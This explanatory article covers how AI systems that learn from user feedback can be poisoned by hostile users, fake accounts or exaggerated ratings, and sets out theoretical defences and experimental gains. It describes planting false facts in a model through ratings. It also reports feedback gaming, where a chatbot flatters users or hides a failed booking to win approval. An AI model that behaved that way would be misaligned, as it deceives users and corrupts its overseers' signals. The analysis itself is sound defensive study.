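# Learning from users without being manipulated: how systems that improve from interaction are misled and protected

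## How systems learn from their users, and where manipulation enters

Many computer systems change in response to the people who use them. Email services adjust their spam filters when people mark messages as junk, and the companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini train new versions partly on people's conversations with the old ones. Large numbers of users catch mistakes that the developers did not foresee, and they do it for free. But the developers do not know most of these people. Some supply false or harmful material on purpose, and others sincerely approve of answers that please them but are wrong.

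A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that writes by computing the probability of each possible continuation of a text and drawing from those probabilities. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. Developers first train a model on a vast body of text and then tune it on human judgments of its answers, usually from paid annotators. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers increasingly want those judgments from users too, because the data cost nothing, satisfied users are good for business, and a model can adapt to individual tastes.

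### One piece of feedback, from the click to the release

Suppose a woman in La Paz, about 3,600 metres above sea level, asks a chatbot what temperature water boils at in her kitchen. The chatbot answers 100 °C. She presses thumbs-down and types that this is the boiling point at sea level.

The provider logs both acts along with the conversation around them. When a Claude user presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID before using it, according to the company's *Is my data used for model training?*. Removing the link protects privacy, but unless someone checks beforehand, it also removes the easiest way to notice that a thousand ratings came from one account.

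The developer then turns the log entry into a feedback signal, meaning anything a user does that ends up as training data. Here the signal can be as small as a prompt, an answer and a label of −1. Staff or software may then discard spam, remove personal details or correct the material. Training only on user data that has passed such a step is called curated training. At Google, human reviewers do part of this work. According to the company's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, they judge whether answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful and write better ones, which Google uses to improve its models.

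Next the developer runs an update, which changes the weights so that "100 °C" becomes a less likely answer to questions like hers. A careful developer then runs a release check, a set of tests the updated model must pass before it replaces the old one. After release everybody gets the changed model, including people who have never rated anything. Its answers shape what they type and click, and that behaviour feeds into the next update, in a cycle engineers call a feedback loop.

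Providers publish little about how they select conversations for training. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations, but not how many are selected or how. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) states that developers typically discard the information in these conversations. Both statements can be true if providers train on a small, filtered share.

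### Ratings, behaviour and supplied text

A thumbs-up or a star rating is explicit feedback. It is easy to read but gives little information. For example, we can't tell from the thumbs-down from La Paz whether the number, the tone or the length was at fault.

Implicit feedback comes from what people do anyway, such as clicking on one result and skipping another, keeping or undoing a suggested edit, rephrasing a question, or complaining. Kleine Buening and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for YES or NO on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and objects that they wanted only YES or NO. Implicit feedback is far more plentiful than ratings and often shows exactly what the mistake was, but it is ambiguous. A click on a headline may mean that the article was good or only that the headline was lurid, and a user who stops replying may be satisfied or fed up.

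Users also supply text of their own, such as corrections, pasted articles and uploaded files. If a developer trains a model to reproduce such text, its writer controls the exact words of the training example, whereas a rating only selects among words the model produced. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the privacy documents of six American developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and found that Google might train on files uploaded with a prompt while Microsoft ruled it out.

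### Shared weights and personal memory

Many chatbots appear to learn within a conversation or from one day to the next without any change to their weights. The software saves notes about a user ("vegetarian, lives in La Paz") and adds them to the model's input when that user returns. This feature, called memory, affects one account, and the user can usually inspect and delete the notes. A hostile user who fills their own memory with nonsense mostly worsens the responses they themselves receive.

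Changes to shared weights affect every user and are hard to undo. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that users can withdraw permission for future training, but their data remain in models already trained and in training runs already under way. King and colleagues add that it is practically impossible to isolate the effect of any single piece of training data. A middle option is for a developer to update a separate set of weights for each person. Kleine Buening and colleagues test personal adaptation with simulated users who have different tastes.

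Systems also differ in when they learn. In a batch update, the developer collects feedback for days or months, selects from it, then trains, tests and releases the model. A continuous system learns while it is in use. Kleine Buening and colleagues present a continuous version of their method, which changes the model after every user reply, and a batch version, which learns from logged conversations, including ones people had with a different model. Continuous learning can fix errors sooner, but batch updates give developers time to find a false rating before it affects the model.

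### Preference tuning

Preference tuning means training a language model to make approved answers more likely and disapproved answers less likely. The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a second model to predict people's judgments and then tunes the chatbot to score well with it. Two newer methods do without the second model. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, set out both, and both rest on one quantity:

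$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is an answer, and π is the probability that a model gives that answer to that prompt. If the old model produced the answer once in 1,000 tries and the new one produces it two times in 1,000, *r* is the logarithm of 2, about 0.69. If the new model produces it half as often, *r* is about −0.69. This log ratio serves as an implicit reward because it is high for answers that training has favoured.

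Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, needs only ratings of single answers. This suits chatbot companies because, as Williams and colleagues point out, users generally rate one answer and seldom compare two. A thumbs-up pushes an answer's *r* above a baseline and a thumbs-down pushes it below. The baseline is the average of *r* over the new model's own answers to the prompt, so it measures how far the model has drifted overall from the old one. At the start of an update the two models are identical, so every answer sits at the baseline, where a rating has the strongest effect. The effect weakens as the answer moves away from the baseline, which limits what a rating can do within one update. But if the developer uses the updated model as the "old" one for the next round, *r* returns to zero and similar ratings can push at full strength again.

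Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does need a comparison between two answers to the same prompt. Training widens the gap between the *r* of the preferred answer and the *r* of the rejected one, which it can do by raising the first or lowering the second.

A system can use a similar ratio to learn from follow-up messages. Kleine Buening and colleagues have the model read the user's complaint and then recompute the probability of each word in its earlier answer. In the YES-or-NO example, the superfluous words become less probable once the model has read the complaint, so the update makes the model less likely to produce them.

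Nothing in these formulas represents whether the answer is true, who rated it, or why.

### Who can mislead the system

A hostile user is a person or group that gives feedback to make a system worse or to make it serve their own ends. Poisoning happens when such a user places data in the training material so that the system learns what they want.

The weakest attacker is a lone user with an ordinary account. Hillel and colleagues define this attacker as someone who chooses the prompt and the rating, while the model always writes the answer. In their experiments, a few hundred interactions were enough to plant false facts in a small model. This result counts against the usual reasons they list for thinking such a user harmless: that thousands of other ratings should drown out one user's, that preference tuning alters tone and style more than knowledge, and that nobody can type a training example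 directly into the system.

A coordinated group is made up of real people acting together. In 2016, for example, users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay got it to post abuse within a day of its release. Each account in such a group has a real owner and may have a normal history. An influence cap limits how much one account can change what the system learns, but the group's total influence still grows with its size. A single attacker can imitate a group by registering many accounts. Security researchers call these fake identities Sybils, and researchers who study ratings and reviews call them shills. Developers can also defend against Sybils by making accounts costly or slow to obtain, but this does not stop real people who already have accounts.

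Honest users, whose feedback reflects what they think of the result even if they are mistaken, can also mislead a system. Williams and colleagues give several reasons why such users reward the wrong things. Users like to hear that they are right. They rate an answer immediately, although bad advice may take months to show its effects. They also cannot see everything the system did. For example, if a chatbot reports a successful booking, the user cannot tell when rating it that the booking failed. A search for malicious accounts will not find these ratings. Training on them can produce feedback gaming, in which the system learns to win approval by flattery, deception or manipulation instead of by serving the user.

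Making a system more responsive to individual users can also make it easier to poison. Suppose only one user, a nurse, notices that a chatbot gives an outdated dose. For the system to learn from her alone, one unknown account must be able to change what everyone is told. A poisoner who submits a record of the same form, with a false dose marked as the good one, would then cause a change of the same size. If the developer requires a hundred accounts to agree, the poisoner needs a hundred accounts, but the nurse has to wait for 99 colleagues. A rule that uses only prompts, answers and ratings cannot distinguish her from the poisoner, so the developer needs other evidence, such as the account's past record, a medical reference or tests of the updated model. It hardly matters who sent a correction when the answer is easy to check, as with a sum or a program that either runs or crashes. The conflict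 is sharpest where checking is difficult and few people know the answer, which is also where a developer has most to learn from users.

### Dark patterns and permission to train

A dark pattern is a design or behaviour that steers people into choices they would not make if fully informed. The term usually describes screens and menus, such as a consent screen that nudges people into sharing their data. It also fits a model that steers people into approving of it, such as a booking assistant that conceals a failure because admitting it earns bad ratings. The consent screen affects whose conversations enter the training data, and the model's behaviour affects how reliable the ratings in those conversations are.

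As of late 2026, the main chatbot providers train on data from personal accounts unless the user opts out, and most offer a setting to do so. Infobae's *Cómo evitar que ChatGPT, Claude y Gemini usen tus conversaciones para entrenar* (2026) reviewed the help pages of those three services in late November, and Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* covers the others in the table.

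| Service | Default for personal accounts | How to refuse | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On | "Improve the model for everyone" | Rated conversations may still go to training |
| Claude | On unless the user declines; new users choose at sign-up | "Help improve our AI models" | Rated conversations may still go to training; those flagged for safety review may train safety models |
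| Gemini | On for adults | A checkbox for chat content under History | Chats sent with feedback may still be used |
| Copilot | On for text, off for voice | "Training on conversation activity" | Chats may still serve advertising and product improvement |
| Grok | On | A data-sharing box in X's privacy settings | Covers public posts on X as well as chats |
| Meta AI | On | None in the US; an objection form in the UK and EU | Chats also feed ad targeting |

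These arrangements change often. In May 2026 Google tied training to a setting called Keep Activity and kept chats for 72 hours when it was off. Infobae found that by late November the control was a checkbox under History, and Google kept chats for about two months with the history off. Switching off training does not end human review. Microsoft may still have people read Copilot conversations, for example to investigate suspected breaches of its rules, according to Business Today's *Can people at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft read your AI chats?*. OpenAI and Anthropic reverse the default for business customers and leave their conversations out of training. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system.

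The exception for ratings matters for the security of the whole cycle. A user who has opted out of training can still send it an entire conversation by rating a response with a thumbs up or down. Ratings, the clearest signal, therefore remain open to everyone, and the opt-out excludes only people who choose to use it, which someone trying to poison a model will not do.

King and colleagues note that most people never change a default, so the default determines most of what a company collects. They also object to the wording of OpenAI's switch, which they say appeals to users' guilt by presenting a private choice as a contribution to the public good. Jennifer King, the study's lead author, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Hey, You Should Probably Check Your Chatbot’s Privacy Settings*, that the label suggests "you're going to make this thing worse if you don't comply."

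The sharpest dispute concerned Anthropic, which until 2025 trained on consumer chats only if users had explicitly agreed. On 28 August 2025 it announced that it would ask every user of its Free, Pro and Max plans to decide whether to allow training, and that it would keep the data of those who did for five years instead of 30 days. It first set the deadline at 28 September and later moved it to 8 October, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. Wheeler (2025) recorded the change in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for Open Terms Archive, which tracks companies' terms of service.

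Existing users saw the choice in a pop-up window. The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* described a large black "Accept" button, a faint "Not now", and a small toggle for training that was already switched on. The article argued that this breaks European data protection law, under which a box ticked in advance does not count as consent. That argument holds only if the company relies on consent as its legal ground. Wheeler found that the updated terms cite "legitimate interest", another ground in the same law, and King and colleagues report that every company in their study that referred to the European rules did the same. On that ground, a regulator would weigh the company's interest against its users' rights, and the state of the toggle would not settle the case. The criticism of the design still holds regardless of the law, because a person who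 clicks the obvious button agrees to something the screen gives them little reason to notice.

Anthropic responds that users have a choice. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) tells them they are "always in control of this setting" and can change it at any time, and in July 2026 the company repeated that users can control whether it trains on their conversations. When reporters asked what had prompted the new policy, the company referred them to its blog post, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic users face a new choice*. These statements do not address the preset toggle or the layout of the window.

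## Mathematical results on the cost of limiting each user's influence

Limiting each user's influence on a system reduces the harm malicious users can do, but it also limits what the system can learn from knowledgeable ones. Theorists have calculated the size of this loss in simplified settings such as spam filters, film recommenders and small groups of annotators. Their results include upper bounds, which guarantee that a particular method never does worse than a stated amount, and lower bounds, which no possible method can beat.

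### The share of false examples a learner can tolerate

The computer scientists Michael Kearns and Ming Li gave an early answer in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, which they first presented in 1988. A learner in their model receives labelled examples, such as emails marked "spam" or "not spam", and has to find a rule that classifies new emails correctly. Each example is honest with probability 1 − β. With probability β, an adversary who knows the true rule replaces it with anything they like. For nearly every learning problem, a learner can guarantee an error rate below ε only if

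$$\beta<\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

A developer can get a filter that misjudges fewer than 10% of emails only if the adversary controls less than about 9.1% of the examples (0.1/1.1). For an error rate below 1%, the limit is about 0.99%.

A numerical example shows why. Suppose that one email in ten is a newsletter and that users regard newsletters as spam, but the learner does not know this yet. Among 1,000 honest examples, about 100 are newsletters marked as spam. The adversary adds 100 newsletters marked as "not spam", so 9.1% of the 1,100 examples are false and the learner has equal evidence for both answers. It would see the same data if users welcomed newsletters and the adversary marked them as spam. Whichever rule the learner picks, it will misclassify every newsletter, and so 10% of the mail, in one of these two cases. A better algorithm does not help, because the data are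 the same in both cases, and neither does more data, because the false examples grow in proportion.

Solving the formula for the error shows that an adversary can force an error of β/(1 − β), which is the number of false examples per honest one. An attacker can increase β by using fake identities.

The outlook is better when the system has some data it can trust. A film recommender can generally rely on the ratings of the person it is advising, since people have little reason to spoil their own recommendations. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2009) proves a bound for this case, covering a class of recommendation algorithms called linear ones. If manipulators produce a share *r* of all the data and the person has already rated *m* products, then

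$$\text{distortion}\le\frac{1}{m}\ln\frac{1}{1-r}$$

where distortion measures how far the manipulators shift the predictions. With *r* at 10%, the bound is 0.105 after one rating and 0.005 after 20. As a person rates more products, it becomes clearer whether they resemble the real customers or the invented ones, and the algorithm gives the invented data less weight. The bound holds even if the manipulators coordinate. But it protects predictions about someone's taste, which their own past ratings reveal. Nothing in the La Paz user's earlier conversations reveals the boiling point of water in her kitchen.

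### The Influence Limiter

A system can also use a person's own ratings to judge the other raters. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* describes an algorithm that does this, the Influence Limiter. Resnick and Sami developed it at the University of Michigan in 2007, when people were already buying and selling votes on the news site Digg.

The recommender predicts whether one person, the target, will like an item. As other people rate the item one after another, the algorithm records how much each rating changes the prediction. Once the target rates the item, the algorithm adds credit to raters who moved the prediction closer to the target's opinion and subtracts it from those who moved it further away. On the next item, it shrinks each rater's effect so that even the most inaccurate rating possible cannot do more harm than the rater's credit plus a small starting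 allowance, *c/n*. The designer chooses *n*, the number of fake identities the system should withstand, and *c*, the total damage the designer will accept from them.

If *c* = 1 and *n* = 100, each new account starts with an allowance of 0.01. Error is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. The system predicts a 50% chance that the target will like a film, and a new rater's opinion would raise this to 90%. If the target then disliked the film, the error would be 0.81 instead of 0.25. This harm of 0.56 is far above the allowance, so the limiter lets the prediction rise only to about 51%, where the possible harm is 0.01. If the target likes the film, the error falls slightly and the rater's allowance grows to about 0.02. Another correct rating of a similar film raises it to about 0.04. After seven correct ratings the allowance is 0.63, so the eighth rating counts in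 full.

A hostile account that misleads the target with its first rating does 0.01 of harm and then has no influence left. If it gives helpful ratings first, it can do more harm later, but at most 0.01 more than the good it did earlier. A hundred such accounts can do a total net harm of 1. Resnick and Sami call a system (*n*, *c*)-robust if an attacker with at most *n* fake identities cannot cause more than *c* of immediate damage, summed over all items.

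Fake accounts also gain nothing by copying. Only changes to the prediction earn credit, so an account that repeats what earlier raters have already established earns none, and raters who want influence do best to rate honestly. (An honest person who arrives late and agrees with everyone earns nothing either.)

Because the limit applies to net damage summed over all items, though, an attacker can gain influence by rating twenty unpromoted films accurately, then use it to promote the one a client has paid for. Resnick and Sami accept this because a cap on net damage lets good raters gain influence over time, which a fixed cap on every item would not. This is reasonable for films, where a good recommendation roughly makes up for a bad one, but much less so for medical advice, since correct answers to twenty minor questions do not make up for a wrong dose.

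### How much honest information the limit discards

While the limiter restrains a new account, it also discards most of the information an honest newcomer provides. Resnick and Sami measure this loss as the extra prediction error the restraint causes. They prove that the total loss for each honest rater, over everything that person rates, is at most of order log(*n/c*). The table continues the film example with *c* = 1 and a rater who is always right.

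| Fake accounts to withstand (*n*) | Starting allowance (*c/n*) | ln(*n/c*) | Correct ratings held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 9.2 | 14 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 13.8 | 21 |

Protecting against 10,000 fake accounts instead of 100 only doubles the loss. This is because a good rater's allowance nearly doubles with each correct rating, so a much smaller starting allowance delays full influence by only a few more ratings.

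The loss falls on a user's first ratings, so it matters little to somebody who rates 2,000 films, but somebody who rates five may never have any real effect. It is measured in information, and most people's ratings contain less information than those of the infallible rater in the table. If a rater is right 60% of the time on questions where guessing gives 50%, about 240 of their ratings supply as much evidence as seven perfect ones.

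Resnick and Sami also prove that any (*n*, *c*)-robust method must, in the worst case, discard information of order log(*n/c*) from every genuine rater, so a better algorithm could not avoid the loss. Their proof uses attackers who rate at random. Among 100 accounts that toss a coin for each film, about 50 get the first film right, 25 get the first two right, and on average 0.8 have a perfect record after seven. An informed newcomer therefore looks the same at first as a lucky guesser. A system that trusted accounts after three correct ratings would trust about a dozen guessers along with the newcomer, and the guessers' next ratings would be noise. With 10,000 guessers, it takes 14 ratings before the expected number of perfect records falls below one. These attackers know nothing about films or the algorithm, so keeping the algorithm secret would not help.

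The loss is unbounded if *n* is. A recommender that could withstand any number of fake identities would have to ignore all its genuine raters, which would make it useless. The designer therefore has to limit *n* by practical means, such as making accounts expensive. Each account can do at most *c/n* of net harm, so an attack becomes unprofitable once an account costs more than that much harm is worth to the attacker. Working systems that use trust scores also require users to earn influence, but usually without the proofs.

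The guarantee also leaves out part of the harm, because Resnick and Sami's measure, which they call myopic, counts only the immediate change that a rating makes to a prediction. A rating can also affect how the system interprets later ratings. For example, an attacker might rate a set of films to make two groups of users look alike, which barely changes any prediction today but causes the system to make wrong predictions from honest ratings next week. Recommenders often use well-known algorithms, so an attacker can work out such effects in advance. The measure would miss even more of the harm in a language model, because every rating the developer trains on changes weights that also produce the answers to unrelated questions.

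### Christiano's reputation protocol

A rater earns credit in the Influence Limiter with one particular target, or with a group of people who all get the same recommendations. The two therefore have to cross paths repeatedly, and on a large marketplace most buyers never meet the same reviewer twice. Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, presents a protocol that does not need repeated meetings and that works even if most users are malicious. (Paul Christiano later helped to develop RLHF.)

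An earlier version, *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014), sets out the mechanism in detail. A central planner keeps a table that gives, for each pair of users or each user and product, the probability that the planner will let the two interact. Every probability starts at 1, so newcomers begin with full trust, whereas the Influence Limiter gives them almost none. After each interaction, the users report how much they gained or lost, and a learning algorithm adjusts the table. It can "join" some pairs, which raises their probabilities, and "cut" others, which lowers them.

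This protects honest users because the learning algorithm's adjustments are, over time, nearly as good as the best fixed adjustment of the same type. One such fixed adjustment connects the members of a group to each other and cuts them off from everybody else. If a group of honest users were doing much worse than they would by dealing only with one another, this adjustment would help them a great deal. But no fixed adjustment can remain much better than the algorithm's own for long, so the group must already be doing nearly as well as it would with that adjustment. The argument doesn't depend on who is in the group, so it holds for all groups at once, including groups with opposite tastes.

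The guarantee is that, after *k* interactions per user, each dishonest user has done the honest ones total harm of at most order ρ*k*^(2/3), where ρ is the most that anyone can gain or lose in one interaction. Christiano also proves that no protocol can lower this limit below order ρ*k*^(1/2). Ignoring constant factors, these two bounds are about 100ρ and 32ρ for *k* = 1,000. The harm per interaction shrinks only slowly as *k* grows. In an example where users exchange favours, Christiano estimates that the 2014 guarantee would require tens of thousands of interactions per user, and that better bounds might reduce this to hundreds.

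Fake identities remain a problem here too, because every extra account adds to the total harm, even though the harm per account does not depend on the community's size. Christiano concedes that the bounds are "not tight enough to discourage such an attack". One remedy the paper suggests is a deposit. A new user would pay at least ρ before dealing with an established user and get the money back if the interaction went well.

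Another remedy is to use information about who knows whom. Christiano (2017), in *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning*, considers a service that makes *k* decisions for each user, and proves that manipulators add a loss of roughly √(*k*α) per user, where α is the manipulators' share of all users. With *k* = 100 and α = 25%, the added loss is about 5 per user, or 0.05 per decision, on a scale where the loss from a single decision can be about 1. If the service also has a map of friendships, α can instead be the share of honest users' friendships that lead to manipulators. At 1%, the added loss falls to 0.01 per decision. A million fake accounts that befriend only each other do not raise this share, so the attacker has to befriend honest users, which is slower and more expensive than registering accounts.

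These protocols let different groups receive different decisions. The planner can steer one group towards a merchant and another group away from it without deciding which group is right. A chatbot could do something similar if it had a separate set of weights for each person. But a chatbot with one shared set of weights has to give both groups the same answer about a drug dose, so the developer still has to decide whom to believe.

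### Users who exaggerate

Some users misreport what they think of a system without wishing to harm it. A user who likes short answers may give a thumbs-down to every long one, including the good ones, hoping to shift the average rating. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this behaviour in preference tuning. In its model, *k* labellers compare pairs of answers, and the developer wants a chatbot that maximizes the labellers' average satisfaction. A training method is strategyproof if no labeller can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the other labellers do.

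Existing methods fail this test, as a small example from the paper's proofs shows. Suppose one labeller cares only about concision and another only about warmth. Answer A scores 1/2 on both, while answer B scores 3/4 on concision and 0 on warmth. If both labellers are honest, A wins with a total satisfaction of 1, against 3/4 for B. Now suppose the first labeller pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like concision. Their reported satisfaction with A drops to 0, so B wins with a total of 3/4, against 1/2 for A. The lie raises the first labeller's true satisfaction from 1/2 to 3/4 and lowers the second's from 1/2 to 0.

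One labeller can do far more damage than this. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which a single labeller claims to care, as strongly as the method permits, about a feature that matters to nobody. An answer that is nearly worthless to everyone scores very high on that feature. The other labellers' preferences are real but mild, and together they weigh slightly less than the one exaggerated claim, so that answer wins. The case was designed as a worst case. Giving every labeller's preferences the same total strength would block this particular lie, but it would also discard honest information about how much people care.

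A training method is strategyproof if no labeller can ever gain by misreporting their preferences, but any such method must either follow one labeller's preferences or only ever choose between the same two answers. This restriction comes from voting theory. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if at least three candidates can win an election and no voter can ever gain by misreporting, then one fixed voter decides every result. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that any election can be rewritten as a preference-tuning problem, with an answer in place of each candidate and a labeller in place of each voter. A strategyproof training method would therefore give a strategyproof voting rule, to which the theorem applies.

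Both options can be very bad. A dictator may pick an answer worth 1 to themselves and almost nothing to anyone else, even though another answer is worth nearly 1 to all *k* labellers. Total satisfaction is then about 1 when it could have been about *k*, so ten labellers get about a tenth of what was possible. Choosing the dictator at random does not help, since each labeller may have a different favourite while all of them share the same close second choice. The loss comes from the voting rule itself, so it remains even if every labeller provides unlimited data. It is smaller when labellers largely agree, because any labeller's favourite is then a good answer for the others.

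### Medians

The theorem does not rule out better methods when preferences have a simple structure. For example, if users state how many words an answer should have and the system uses the median, or middle value, each user does best by telling the truth. Suppose five users say 80, 100, 120, 150 and 200. The mean is 130 and the median is 120. If the fifth user, who wants longer answers, claims to want 10,000 words, the mean jumps to 2,090 but the median stays at 120. If they claim to want 50, the median drops to 100, even further from the 200 they want.

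An attacker can still control the median with enough fake accounts. If six are added to these five users and each asks for 10,000 words, the fake accounts form a majority and the median becomes 10,000. Honest outliers also have little effect on the median. If 99 users endorse the outdated dose and one nurse gives the right one, the median stays at the outdated dose, just as it would if her report were false.

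A chatbot's answers differ in many ways at once, and its developer can only estimate what each labeller wants. Kleine Buening and colleagues adapt the median to this setting with a method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of preferences that best fits a labeller's comparisons. The method computes an MLE and a margin of error for each labeller. It then takes the median across labellers separately for each feature, such as concision or warmth. Repeating this for all preferences within the margins of error gives a range of possible medians. Finally, the method trains the chatbot to do as well as possible under the least favourable median in that range.

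The result is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates can shift a median in ways that reward a lie. With *d* features and *n* comparisons per labeller, the most that anyone can gain by misreporting is of order √(*d/n*), multiplied by a factor for how well the comparisons cover the chatbot's possible behaviours. Four times as many comparisons halve the possible gain. If the labellers are honest, the chatbot falls short of the best achievable satisfaction by at most roughly

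$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

again leaving out constants and the coverage factor. Adding labellers shrinks √(*d/k*) but enlarges *k*√(*d/n*). To keep the latter steady while doubling the number of labellers, a developer needs four times as many comparisons from each of them. This fits a small team of paid annotators better than a chatbot's public, where a million people might rate three answers each.

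The method also requires assumptions that the impossibility result does not. Satisfaction must be a weighted sum of known features, and the developer must be able to set each feature independently, which means the chatbot could be as brief as possible and as thorough as possible in the same answer. The median preference must also be close to the average. If one user in ten depends on a feature, such as descriptions for blind people, and the other nine are indifferent, the median weight on that feature is zero no matter how many users take part.

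### Slow drift

An attacker can make thousands of small reports that each look normal, instead of one extreme report. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses this attack on a simple anomaly detector. The detector stores the average, or centre, of the data it has accepted as normal, and raises an alarm when a new point lies further than a fixed radius from the centre. Each accepted point updates the centre, so the attacker submits points just inside the boundary, always on the same side, to drag the centre towards something the detector would currently reject.

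If the attacker controls a share ν of the training data, the expected displacement of the centre, measured in radii, grows towards a limit of ν/(1 − ν). An attacker needs a third of the data to move the centre by half a radius, and with 5% can move it by only about a twentieth of a radius, however long the attack lasts. Kloft and Laskov consider this a much stronger guarantee than the one they obtain for an attacker who supplies all the new data. That attacker's effort must grow exponentially with the distance, but the distance has no limit.

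Each hostile point moves the centre outwards by an amount proportional to the radius, wherever the centre is. Each honest point moves it back in proportion to how far it has already moved. The displacement reaches its limit when these effects cancel, which happens when the displacement, measured in radii, equals the ratio of hostile to honest points. The same ratio sets the forced error in Kearns and Li's model.

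This balance can fail. The pull back weakens if the centre moves so far that the detector starts to reject honest data, or if honest users' views shift along with the system. For example, people who learn a wrong dose from a chatbot may later rate that dose as correct, and their honest feedback then holds the error in place. In preference tuning, the resistance to further change can also disappear with every round, because ratings regain their full strength when the developer takes the updated model as the new starting point.

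### Waiting for the truth

An influence limit can reward good raters only if the system can eventually determine who was right. The Influence Limiter relies on the target's own later rating, and Christiano's planner relies on users' later reports of what they gained or lost. This works for films, because the target is the authority on what the target likes, but no user's rating can settle whether a drug dose is correct. If the target gives a thumbs-up to a plausible but wrong dose, the limiter credits the account that planted it and penalizes the nurse. The effects of bad advice may take months to appear, as Williams and colleagues noted of ordinary ratings, and many users never learn of them. Influence then goes to the accounts whose feedback best predicts what pleases people, which encourages feedback gaming.

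The Influence Limiter and Christiano's planner both learn from one event before they handle the next. Christiano notes that when many interactions happen at once, the protocol's losses grow at least in proportion to their number. A developer who trains on a month of conversations in one batch faces a similar problem. Unless the rule also covers the batch as a whole, an account with an allowance of 0.01 can use the full allowance in each of a thousand conversations before anyone checks the first.

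Developers can guard against misleading ratings by having someone they trust check a few items. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt et al., 2016) studies a crowd of workers who rate items, some of whom are unreliable or hostile, and a trusted manager who can check a few items. The manager wants to collect almost all the good items while letting in at most a small share ε of bad ones. If a fraction β of the items is good, the manager needs to check only about 1/(βε²) items, up to constant and logarithmic factors, however large the crowd is. For β = 1/2 and ε = 10%, the formula gives 200 checks. Halving ε quadruples the manager's work and requires 16 times as many ratings from each worker.

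## Experiments on how much a model gains from user conversations

Limiting users' influence on a model somewhat reduces what it learns, and how much this matters depends on how much the model can learn from its users. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has reported gains from training on its customers' behaviour. Other researchers have measured the gains with logged conversations, simulated users and games. Most of their evidence comes from three methods published in 2026, all of which train on the text that follows a model's answer instead of on ratings.

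### Learning from the user's next message

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening and colleagues call their method Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) from User Interactions. As the first section explained, the method compares the probability of each word in an answer before and after the model has read the user's reply. More precisely, it scores tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the second computation, the training program adds the reply to the prompt, with a note that this is a future message that should guide the answer. The score of each token is

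$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

where *x* is the conversation so far, *o* is the user's next message, *y<sub>i</sub>* is the token and *y<sub><i</sub>* stands for the tokens before it. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

In the YES-or-NO example, the model answered "YES, water is wet." and the user replied "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the model first gave "YES" a probability of 60%, and gives it 90% once the complaint is in the prompt. The score of "YES" is then ln(0.9/0.6), or about 0.4. Suppose also that the probability of the comma after "YES" falls from 70% to 7%, because the complaint makes the answer much more likely to end there. The comma's score is ln(0.1), or about −2.3. (These probabilities are invented, but the signs match the paper's example.) After the update, the model is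 more likely to stop at "YES" when somebody else asks such a question, even though that person has not complained. A thumbs-down would have lowered the probability of the whole answer, including the correct first word.

Distillation means training one model to match the probabilities of another, called the teacher. In SDPO, the teacher is the same model with the user's message in its prompt, so the method doesn't need a stronger model, ratings, or a second model to predict people's judgments.

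### Results on real conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They mainly used WildFeedback, a subset of about 3% of WildChat, chosen because the users complain, correct the chatbot or ask for revisions. After dropping conversations without a follow-up message, they had 14,000 conversations containing about 50,000 interactions. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the logged answers, so the four models learned from users' reactions to other models' mistakes.

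The table gives scores in per cent before and after training. In AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, another language model compares the model's answers with reference answers. IFEval uses a program to check whether a model followed instructions such as a word limit, and MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The two Olmo entries are the same model before and after preference tuning with DPO.

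| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard, maths and coding | ArenaHard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

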